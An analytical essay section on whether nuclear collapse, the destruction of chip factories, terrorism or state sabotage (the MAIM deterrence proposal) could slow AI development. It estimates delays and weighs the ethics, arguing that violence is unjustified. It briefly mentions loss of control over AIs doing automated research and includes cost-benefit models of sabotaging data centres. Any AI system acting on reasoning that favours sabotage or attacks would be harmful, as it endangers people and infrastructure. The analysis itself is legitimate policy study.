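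Some countries might avoid the worst of the famine. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether factories could make food from microbes or by chemical synthesis if all farming stopped overnight. Feeding the whole US population this way would take about 16% of the country's annual natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and factories costing $530 billion. It would be difficult to build the factories before stored food ran out, and the calculation assumes that industry still works. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could set off failures in water, power, trade and government far from the explosions.

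Even in the worst of these estimates, more than a billion people survive. The damage would also be uneven. In the largest scenario, Australia could still feed its population, although many refugees would probably arrive. A surviving industrial country could resume AI research long before the rest of the world had recovered.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse of civilisation could lead directly to extinction. She considered a catastrophe that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter, and thought it very unlikely that all 800 million survivors would die. Even if 99.99% of people were killed, leaving 800,000, she thought extinction fairly unlikely. Her estimate of the chance of extinction passes 50% only somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

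Rodriguez reasoned partly that survivors could live on leftover food and supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish, and partly that they would be scattered. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died would be 0.99 to the power 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be about 45%. The assumption of independence is optimistic because a nuclear winter would affect every group at once. She also set aside the possibility of a second catastrophe.

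People could survive without ever regaining modern technology. In a later draft on technological stagnation, Rodriguez assumed that survivors had fallen back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return quickly, because it began independently in several regions once the climate stabilised after the last ice age. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of innovation. Rodriguez's best guess was that industrialisation would normally take 10,000 years from the start of farming, and her pessimistic guess was 90,000. She then assumed that inherited tools, books and institutions would make it 3 to 90 times faster, so survivors would need 100 to 3,700 years to industrialise again, or 1,000 to 33,000 on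 the pessimistic guess.

She used these times to calculate a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. The calculation covers only the risk that a natural disaster would wipe people out before they had rebuilt, and uses an annual risk of 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, an upper bound based on the shorter history of *Homo sapiens*, her pessimistic timescale gives only 32% to 93%. Neither version includes the risk of another nuclear war or of a society that stops advancing, so the 97% is closer to the chance of surviving long enough to rebuild than to the chance of rebuilding. Rodriguez has since said that she considers stagnation somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse as one of the three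 main types of existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*.

A recovering civilisation might also lack energy. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since used up many of the easiest deposits of fossil fuel. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, points out that without such fuels one person's modern energy use would require 14 horses and more than 100 people working around the clock. Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. A single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could also supply some of the heat. She is much less confident that there would be enough fuel for civilisation to recover many times, as it would have to in Vinge's "Wheel of Time".

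This optimism comes from a small circle. Dartnell supervised the work, Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with him and the researcher Haydn Belfield, and the philosopher William MacAskill advised on the larger project. Even so, Dartnell thinks civilisation would probably collapse if half the population died, whereas Rodriguez expects some regions to keep their essential systems running.

### What a collapse would leave behind

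A delay of thousands of years would require survivors to lose most of today's knowledge of computing, which is hard to imagine. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, roughly 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

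Books would not preserve all technical knowledge. Europeans lost the Roman method of making concrete for many centuries, although the Pantheon was still standing. Skills also disappear more easily in small populations, where fewer pupils turn out better than their teachers. Making advanced chips depends heavily on such skills and on suppliers in many countries, so the loss of Taiwan's chip industry alone would be a serious setback. Existing processors outside the war zone could keep running while they had electricity and spare parts. Some copies of trained AI models would probably survive. If survivors could run them, the models might help with rebuilding and shorten the delay.

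Survivors would also know that machine intelligence was possible, which Good could only conjecture. They might decide that technology had ruined the world and refuse to develop it again, but Rodriguez doubts that this would last. Every group would have to keep refusing for centuries, while any group that gave in would gain an immediate advantage. Forcing everyone to comply would itself require advanced weapons and surveillance. Vinge's argument about incentives therefore applies more strongly to scattered survivors than to modern governments, which can at least negotiate and inspect one another's laboratories.

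### The odds of survival

Suppose, for the moment, that all that matters is whether humanity survives with its potential intact. Let *p* be the chance that AI destroys that potential if no collapse happens, *u* the chance that humanity never recovers from a collapse, and *q* the chance that AI destroys the rebuilt world. Without a collapse, the chance of success is 1 − *p*. After a collapse, humanity has to recover and then survive AI as well, so the chance is (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*). The collapse improves the odds only if

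(1 − *u*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *q* < (*p* − *u*) / (1 − *u*).

If *p* is 20% and *u* is 10%, *q* has to be below about 11%. The collapse would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half to break even, without counting the deaths it would cause. The table gives the upper limit on *q* for other values of *p* and *u*.

| Chance of never recovering (*u*) | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
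|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 2% | 18% | 48% |
| 10% | impossible | 11% | 44% |
| 20% | impossible | impossible | 38% |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5%, the low end of the range Grace reports for the median AI researcher, would have almost no reason to hope for a collapse, even if Rodriguez's optimistic view of recovery is right. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, a fairly small improvement would be enough to justify that hope, so the formula alone does not rule it out.

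This calculation leaves out further collapses. If a recovering world has a 30% chance of collapsing again before it reaches advanced AI, and each collapse has the same 10% chance of being final, the chance of ever reaching advanced AI is about 86% instead of 90%. With *p* still at 20%, *q* would now have to be below about 7%. These figures are illustrative, and the odds could be worse if each collapse left less fuel for the next recovery.

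Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, treats the existential risk facing a recovered civilisation as uncertain. A rebuilt world could be more careful, because people remembered the catastrophe or because one surviving state was powerful enough to set the rules. It could also be less cooperative. Rodriguez expects hoarding and violent conflict over supplies in the early years, and survivors might distrust one another for generations, especially if they blamed each other for the war. Countries would have to rebuild treaties and inspection agencies from nothing. Poorer countries would feel more pressure to take whatever advantage AI offered and have less money to make it safe. They would also have old textbooks, so they might build dangerous systems sooner after industrialising than the present world did.

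Recovery would be likely after a limited war, but states might behave much as they did before, so *q* could be close to *p*. A war destructive enough to transform world politics would also be more likely to prevent recovery.

### Counting the dead

Counting the war's victims changes the comparison. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a 20% chance of AI killing everyone means an expected loss of about 1.7 billion lives. A war that starved 5 billion people would kill about three times as many, even if it removed the risk from AI completely. For people now alive, such a war could be the lesser evil only if the chance of AI killing everyone were above about 60%.

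80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99% of people, because it would also mean losing all future generations. On that view, a small improvement in humanity's long-term odds could outweigh billions of deaths. But the same view gives equally enormous weight to the chance that the collapse is permanent, and we know *u* no better than *q*.

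Turchin and his co-authors do not explain why they find destructive methods morally unacceptable, but some reasons are easy to give. The deaths would be nearly certain, while the benefit would depend on three guesses. Most people also think it wrong to kill billions of innocent people as a means to an end, regardless of the calculated benefit. And if many people were each prepared to act on their own estimate of *p*, the first to act would probably be someone whose estimate was much too high. This is a case of the unilateralist's curse, which Turchin and his co-authors mention when discussing groups that believe they can build safe AI.

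The formula also compares a collapse only with doing nothing. If *u* is 10%, humanity's chance of success after a collapse cannot exceed 90%, even if the rebuilt world faces no risk from AI. A treaty or safety programme that cut *p* from 20% to 10% would give the same 90% chance without killing anyone.

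## Destroying or closing chip factories and data centres

Closing the factories that make advanced chips would be a much narrower way to slow AI than a war or an economic collapse. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, revised several times since), the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen examines whether anyone could do it. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper.

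### Gwern's argument

The argument rests on three claims: slower progress in hardware would change what software people can write, including AI; a few very expensive factories make the most advanced chips; and states could close or destroy those factories, although terrorists could not. If they hold, a sufficiently powerful state or coalition could slow computing by regulating the factories, with military force as a last resort.

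Gwern asks only whether destroying or closing chip factories is feasible, and does not argue that anyone should do it. More expensive computing would slow economic growth, and he points out that poverty kills. He also thinks it is easy to make mistakes when arguing about the order in which technologies will arrive. Justifying the policy would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here", so he assumes somebody else has made it.

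He means the order in which AI designed from scratch and whole brain emulation arrive. Emulation involves scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Estimates of the computing power it needs range from 10^18 operations a second, which Gwern expected supercomputers to reach by 2019, to 10^43, which the same trend puts at 2111. AI designed from scratch might need far less if researchers find algorithms more efficient than the brain's. Slower hardware progress therefore makes emulation less likely to come first, while slower progress in algorithms makes it more likely. Slowing both kinds of progress might only postpone both technologies. The order matters to people who think emulations would be dangerous and untrustworthy, but others would prefer emulations to come first.

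This division was reasonable in 2012, but it fits today's AI badly. Companies train their most capable systems with enormous amounts of compute, so a shortage of chips would delay AI as well as emulation, though it might still delay emulation more.

Gwern's evidence that production is concentrated has held up better. A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and he puts the cost of one for the generation of chips that Taiwan's TSMC plans for 2028 at more than $32 billion. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars. When he wrote, twenty companies could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest.

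Regulation might push production into smaller factories, but Gwern argues that this would still raise prices and slow progress, as the regulators intended, because manufacturers produce better and cheaper goods by making more of the same thing. He also doubts that anyone could build an advanced factory in secret, because it is large and uses so much water and power, whereas an illegal drug laboratory can use century-old chemistry in a small room. This answers Kurzweil's warning about underground research better than Joy did, but only for making chips, since a researcher who already has the chips can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

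Gwern's best evidence that lost production doesn't simply come back is the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit an area with about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Until then the price of storage had halved roughly every year. Gwern assumed that prices would resume falling at the old rate from their new, higher level, and predicted that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. Costs at the storage company Backblaze took two years to return to their level before the floods, while industry forecasters had expected a year at most.

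But the floods were probably not the only cause. Mergers were also reducing the number of hard-drive makers to three, which weakened competition, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. The case shows that a disruption can continue after repairs are finished, but it is unclear how much of the later slowdown the floods caused.

### Whether a state would do it

Gwern compares slowing Moore's law with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He counts only eight nuclear powers 67 years after Hiroshima, although most people at the start of the nuclear age thought proliferation was inevitable. The latecomers' bombs were also crude. He concludes that the most advanced version of a technology is much easier to suppress than a decades-old version.

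The same history gives a reason to doubt that any government would attack the factories. In the late 1940s, some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, or to put all nuclear weapons under a world government. The United States had a monopoly and knew that the weapons worked, but it still chose an arms race. Since the case for attacking chip factories is weaker in every respect, Gwern predicts with "~100% confidence" that no conventional military attack will ever be made to delay AI.

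Gwern's argument is too confident now that governments treat AI as a source of national power. A state might attack a rival's facilities to avoid falling behind, and some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. The argument is stronger against the idea that a state would destroy its own or its allies' factories for everyone's safety.

Regulation would need China's cooperation, which Gwern thought very unlikely. He expected the Chinese government to put economic growth first and to see an agreement as a Western attempt to hold China back. When he wrote, every advanced factory was in the United States or an allied country, but a leading Chinese chip designer hoped to match Intel by about 2031. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed a moratorium on faster chips modelled on the control of nuclear fuel, later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed restricting hardware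 could work. More recent treaty proposals would again restrict hardware, with inspections.

### Losing Taiwan's factories

A war over Taiwan would come closest to testing these claims. The island makes 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to Mickle's *New York Times* report *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. American officials have told technology executives in secret briefings that a Chinese blockade could cut off the supply.

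*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay whose author claims no expertise on China, argues that a war over Taiwan could easily start for reasons unconnected with AI, before either government thinks superintelligence is close. At the time, users of the forecasting site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay criticises most AI forecasts for leaving out the possibility of such a war.

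The essay cites very different estimates of the damage. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another is that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". These estimates largely concern different things. Catching up with TSMC's methods takes skill, while restoring world production also requires replacing factories, toolmakers and suppliers of materials. The longer estimate also assumes that Taiwan's engineers would be unavailable and that factories elsewhere couldn't get the Taiwanese supplies they depend on. Neither figure is a forecast of how long AI would be delayed.

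Since people made these estimates, some production has begun to move out of Taiwan. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and TSMC has repeatedly expanded its plans for Arizona, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But AI companies have also come to depend on a fast-growing supply of new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

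Turchin and colleagues think that closing the world's 200 or so chip factories would work only indirectly, because there may already be enough computers to create AI. With AI computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all that has ever been sold is less than a year old. If every factory closed today, the world would keep its existing computers, but in a year it would have only 40% of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had, and in two years 16%. Whether the existing stock is enough for superintelligence is unknown, but it is much less than companies are planning to use.

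A war would also affect who builds advanced AI and how. The essay on Taiwan suggests that the United States might keep its lead, since China relies on Taiwanese chips too, and American companies would have the Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the war, the author expects secret crash programmes, attacks on chip factories and data centres, and little room for safety research. The war might therefore delay AI by several years but still leave the world less able to handle it.

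Data centres are easier to replace than chip factories. A very large one takes about two years to build. During Iran's war with the United States and Israel in early 2026, Iran struck several data centres in the Gulf states, and some of Amazon's cloud services went down. Iran also threatened a much larger site being built for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) predicted little effect on the worldwide growth of compute unless the war escalated dramatically. The Gulf was unlikely to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and companies could build elsewhere.

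### How much time a loss of hardware buys

Losing hardware delays AI by less than the size of the loss suggests, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate compares training compute with capability, which the paper measures by combining 179 models' scores on 38 tests into a single scale. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold.

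Together these rates multiply "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, by 5 × 6 = 30 every year. A thousandfold gain takes log 1,000 / log 30, or about 2.0 years. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving, it would take log 1,000 / log 6, or 3.9 years. If 90% of all compute were lost and growth then continued at the old rate, researchers would make up the tenfold loss in log 10 / log 30, or about 0.7 years.

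| What happens to hardware and research | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---:|
| Nothing interferes | 2.0 |
| Chips stop improving, but spending keeps growing | 2.3 |
| 90% of compute is lost, then growth continues | 2.7 |
| Compute stays at today's level | 3.9 |
| 90% of compute is lost and never replaced | 5.1 |
| Compute stays at today's level and algorithmic progress runs at half speed | 7.7 |

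Closing the chip factories but not the data centres would cause a longer delay than destroying the data centres but not the factories, even though it would destroy no computers. The closures would be more like the 3.9-year case, and the destruction would resemble the 2.7-year case.

Slowing Moore's law would achieve much less. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by only about 49% a year, while the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold, so most of the fivefold annual growth in compute comes from higher spending. If chips stopped improving tomorrow and spending kept growing, a thousandfold gain in compute would arrive only about three months late. But spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, so chip quality would matter more over a decade.

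The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' method depends on how much a model gains from extra compute alone, which they could measure for only three families of models, all from Meta. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. With no algorithmic progress, freezing compute would stop the gains. At 50-fold a year, a thousandfold gain would take 1.3 years with growing compute and 1.8 years with compute frozen. They also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. If some of the best ideas help only in very large runs, a freeze would delay progress by more than the table shows.

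The most important omission is that algorithmic research needs compute. Researchers find better methods by training models and comparing the results, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks this use separately from training and running the finished models. With 90% fewer chips, researchers could run far fewer experiments, and the AI agents that now do some of the research at OpenAI would also have fewer chips to run on. The "half speed" in the last row of the table only illustrates how much this could matter. Nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress would slow if researchers lost most of their compute.

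Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. If the same is true of other companies, limiting the size of training runs would delay progress even less than the table implies. But Kaplan also thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, so losing enough of it to stop experiments could be much more serious.

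AI companies might also get round a shortage. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, so after a disaster they could outbid other users for the surviving chips, or a government could give them the chips. If the world lost 90% of its AI compute, OpenAI might lose a much smaller share. Over a longer period, though, the stock would shrink as chips wore out. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the table is best read as showing that a one-off loss would probably cause a delay of months, while a lasting halt in production might cause a delay of several years.

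### Machine-breakers and Kaczynski

Civilians have tried to stop technologies by force before. In 1811 English textile workers who called themselves Luddites began breaking knitting frames, and they later broke machines for finishing cloth. Most of them objected less to machinery than to employers who used it to cut wages and sell inferior goods. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Manufacturers replaced the machines and the industry kept mechanising.

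Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. But farm labour was so cheap that the machines had saved farmers little money, and many were in no hurry to replace them. A company that lost a data centre today would want to replace it quickly.

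Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), which the *Washington Post* printed after he offered to stop killing in return, he argued that modern technology is a single system, so people cannot keep its good parts without the bad. He thought that new devices together take away people's control over their own lives, even though each one looks like an improvement. He warned that people might let machines make more and more decisions until they depended on them too much to switch them off. He concluded that reform was hopeless and that only the collapse of the system would restore freedom.

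Joy quoted the passage about machines in his essay and admitted he found some merit in it, although he considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

Kaczynski also distinguished technology that a small community can maintain from technology that depends on large organisations. He thought the second kind would disappear if those organisations broke down and would take centuries to rebuild. Advanced chips are a good example of the second kind. He accepted that the breakdown would have to happen everywhere at roughly the same time, because dictatorships that kept their technology might otherwise dominate everyone else. He admitted that nobody could guarantee this timing, and he accepted that many people would die. His plan would therefore cause all the harm of a global catastrophe, and a small group could not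 plausibly carry it out. Computers improved as fast as ever during the 17 years of his campaign.

Someone might instead use violence to frighten governments into stopping AI. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved three of their 42 policy aims, or 7%. Those that attacked civilians more often than military targets achieved none. Abrahms's explanation is that people judge a group's aims by its actions, so a public under attack decides that the attackers want to destroy its society and sees no point in making concessions.

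His sample leaves out older campaigns, including some against colonial rule that arguably succeeded. Another political scientist, Robert Pape, counted about half of the suicide-bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2001 as having won some concession. But most of those campaigns aimed to make a foreign army leave, which one government could order. Stopping AI would require several rival governments to give in and then make sure the others complied.

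Gwern adds that a group fighting AI could offer its members very little, since success would mean only that chips got no faster. He also thinks the owners of chip factories could protect them against small groups for a trivial fraction of the construction cost. He expects that even a network that carried out attacks in several neighbouring countries would delay progress by years rather than decades, because companies would rebuild elsewhere. Most attacks would probably cause a shorter delay. At the growth rates used above, destroying 1% of the world's AI compute would set progress back by about one day.

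### Attacks since 2025

AI companies have already faced threats and violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a threat that it linked to a former member of the protest group Stop AI, *Wired* reported. In April 2026 a man threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. The same month someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note opposing data centres. In September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers", according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026).

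Many opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water or noise rather than superintelligence. None of these incidents appears to have delayed an AI model. They are more likely to affect AI through politics, by making companies more secretive or by making people who want regulation look dangerous.

Some activists hope that extremists will make moderates seem reasonable by comparison. In a 2015 study of mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed group on the same side brought no general benefit and tended to reduce participation. Those campaigns mostly sought to overthrow governments or win independence, so they are only a rough guide to a movement that wants a new law.

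### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who has thought hard about AI might still conclude that an attack would be justified in this one case. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave a reason to distrust that conclusion in their 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, whether it happens depends on the person who thinks most favourably of it, even if everyone else decides against it.

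If an attack would do more harm than good, one person who wrongly decides otherwise is enough to cause that harm, even if almost everyone else judges well. If 1,000 people are worried enough to consider an attack, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of judging correctly, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 people, it is more than 99%.

The person who acts is also likely to be badly mistaken. If people's estimates of the benefit are normally distributed around the truth, the most optimistic of 1,000 people will on average overestimate it by more than three standard deviations. Gwern makes the same point about violence. Most people regard it as a last resort, so those who turn to it tend to be those who have most exaggerated the danger.

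Real judgements are not independent, because worried people read the same arguments and talk to one another. A lone error is therefore less likely than the calculation suggests, but a mistake in a popular argument could mislead many people at once. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that anyone in this position treat other people's refusal to act as evidence and defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. If the 1,000 people in the example had to vote first, the chance of a wrong decision would be almost zero. The same reasoning applies to a company that releases a dangerous system because it is more optimistic than everyone else who could have built one.

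The main groups campaigning for a pause reject violence. PauseAI, which wants an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI, requires its volunteers to act peacefully and condemned the April attack in San Francisco. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, also commits to nonviolence. It said it had warned the police and OpenAI in November 2025 about its former member.

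Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a worldwide ban, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Critics took this as encouragement to terrorists. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing how states would enforce an agreement, and that he opposes attacks by individuals, which could not stop AI in other countries.

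## States threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

Governments might also threaten force without agreeing on a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that each great power threaten to sabotage any AI project that might put it at a rival's mercy. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction (MAD).

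### How the threat would work

A government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have reason to fear that the rival could use the system to develop weapons nobody could resist, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. A promise of peaceful use would offer little reassurance, because nobody could enforce it once the rival had superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a capable state would disable the project before it succeeded, and that a government expecting this would not try to gain dominance.

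"Superintelligence Strategy" treats fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion", as the most important thing to deter. Thousands of AIs would design their successors on their own, which could start an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People would supervise very little of the work, so it would be easier to lose control of the AIs.

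A worried state would begin with spying and covert interference that spoils a rival's training runs. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for starting with milder measures: the target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker can find out whether those measures are enough.

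Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already close to this situation, because the biggest data centres are hard to hide and security at AI companies is poor. But they say governments would need to work to maintain it. Governments should tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop inspections that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. They should also avoid protecting their projects so well that only a large attack could stop them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

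That condition is in tension with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a project that a rival's spies can easily get into is also easier for criminals to steal from.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither has a reason to strike first, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a rival's AI project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that this inverts Cold War logic, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

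In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, keeps enough weapons to retaliate and can be almost sure that the retaliation will succeed. The weapons stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney believe that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

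*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is the wrong test. It compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and says that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. Developers who expect sabotage have a reason to hold back even if they would never learn who did it. This is a fair answer if the only aim is to make the project fail, but it fits the escalation ladder less well, because the early steps are supposed to send a message. A company that finds a training run spoiled cannot negotiate with an unknown saboteur, and it may blame its own software.

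### Prediction or recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* often doesn't make clear whether it is predicting what states will do or recommending what they should do. One of its authors, replying to Wildeford and Delaney below their article, admitted that the paper could have been clearer. It predicts that states can cripple each other's AI projects and will have strong reasons to, and it recommends that they keep it that way even if new methods make AI projects easier to hide or defend.

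Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability based on personal judgement, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. The steps are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%), that China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes that delay, so the chance of it on these figures is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

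Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether MAIM is desirable. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future under American dominance would be than one shared with China. Someone who favours MAIM would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, while someone who would rather the United States raced ahead would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

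### When sabotage would be worthwhile

A state has reason to sabotage a project when the loss it expects to avert is greater than the direct cost of the attack plus the expected cost of escalation. In symbols, it attacks if

*d* × *t* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *w* × *W*.

Here *L* is the loss if the rival's project succeeds, *d* is the chance that the project would cause that loss, *t* is the chance of acting in time, and *s* is the share of the danger that a timely attack removes. On the other side, *C* is the direct cost, *w* is the chance that the attack leads to war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

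Suppose falling under a rival's domination counts as a loss of 100, a war as a loss of 200 and carrying out the attack as a loss of 2. Suppose also that *d* and *t* are both 80%, *s* is 50% and *w* is 10%. The state then expects an attack to avert a loss of 32 and incur a loss of 22, so it attacks. These numbers are invented, but they help show what MAIM's critics dispute. Each row of the table changes one number.

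| Change | Loss averted | Cost | Attack? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 32 | 22 | Yes |
| The project is harder to judge (*d* = 30%) | 12 | 22 | No |
| No single advance looks decisive (*L* = 50) | 16 | 22 | No |
| There is less warning (*t* = 40%) | 16 | 22 | No |
| The project is dispersed (*s* = 25%) | 16 | 22 | No |
| War is more likely (*w* = 20%) | 32 | 42 | No |

A small covert attack can reduce a state's expected losses even when a large one would not. Suppose it removes only 5% of the danger, which averts an expected loss of 3.2. If the attack itself involves a loss of 0.5 and its 0.5% chance of leading to war adds an expected loss of 1, the state still comes out ahead. A government might therefore interfere with a rival's project repeatedly without ever being willing to bomb it. MIRI describes a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, though it admits that the sample is small. The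 American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, only more slowly.

### Seeing the danger in time

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold uses this case to argue that governments could miss a real breakthrough, or attack a country that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

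False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is a real attempt at superintelligence, and that a spy agency raises the alarm about 80% of the real attempts and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, the 50 real attempts would cause 40 alarms and the 950 harmless projects would cause 95. Only about 30% of alarms would then be correct, the lower value of *d* in the table.

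A government with poor information might still attack, though. If it thought domination ten times as bad as the table assumes, a 30% chance would be more than enough to justify an attack. Arnold expects each side to worry that the other is about to strike and to feel pressure to go first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had warned earlier in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would bring these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are largely right about the spying and the fear, but a government that follows their advice also leaves its own projects exposed and announces that it is ready to attack.

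The critics also doubt that anyone could say what would justify an attack. Research is automated gradually, and there is no obvious threshold for how much automation is too much. A government that judged each advance separately might never find one worth a war. It could instead look ahead and try to identify its last good chance to act, but neither it nor its rival could know when that would be.

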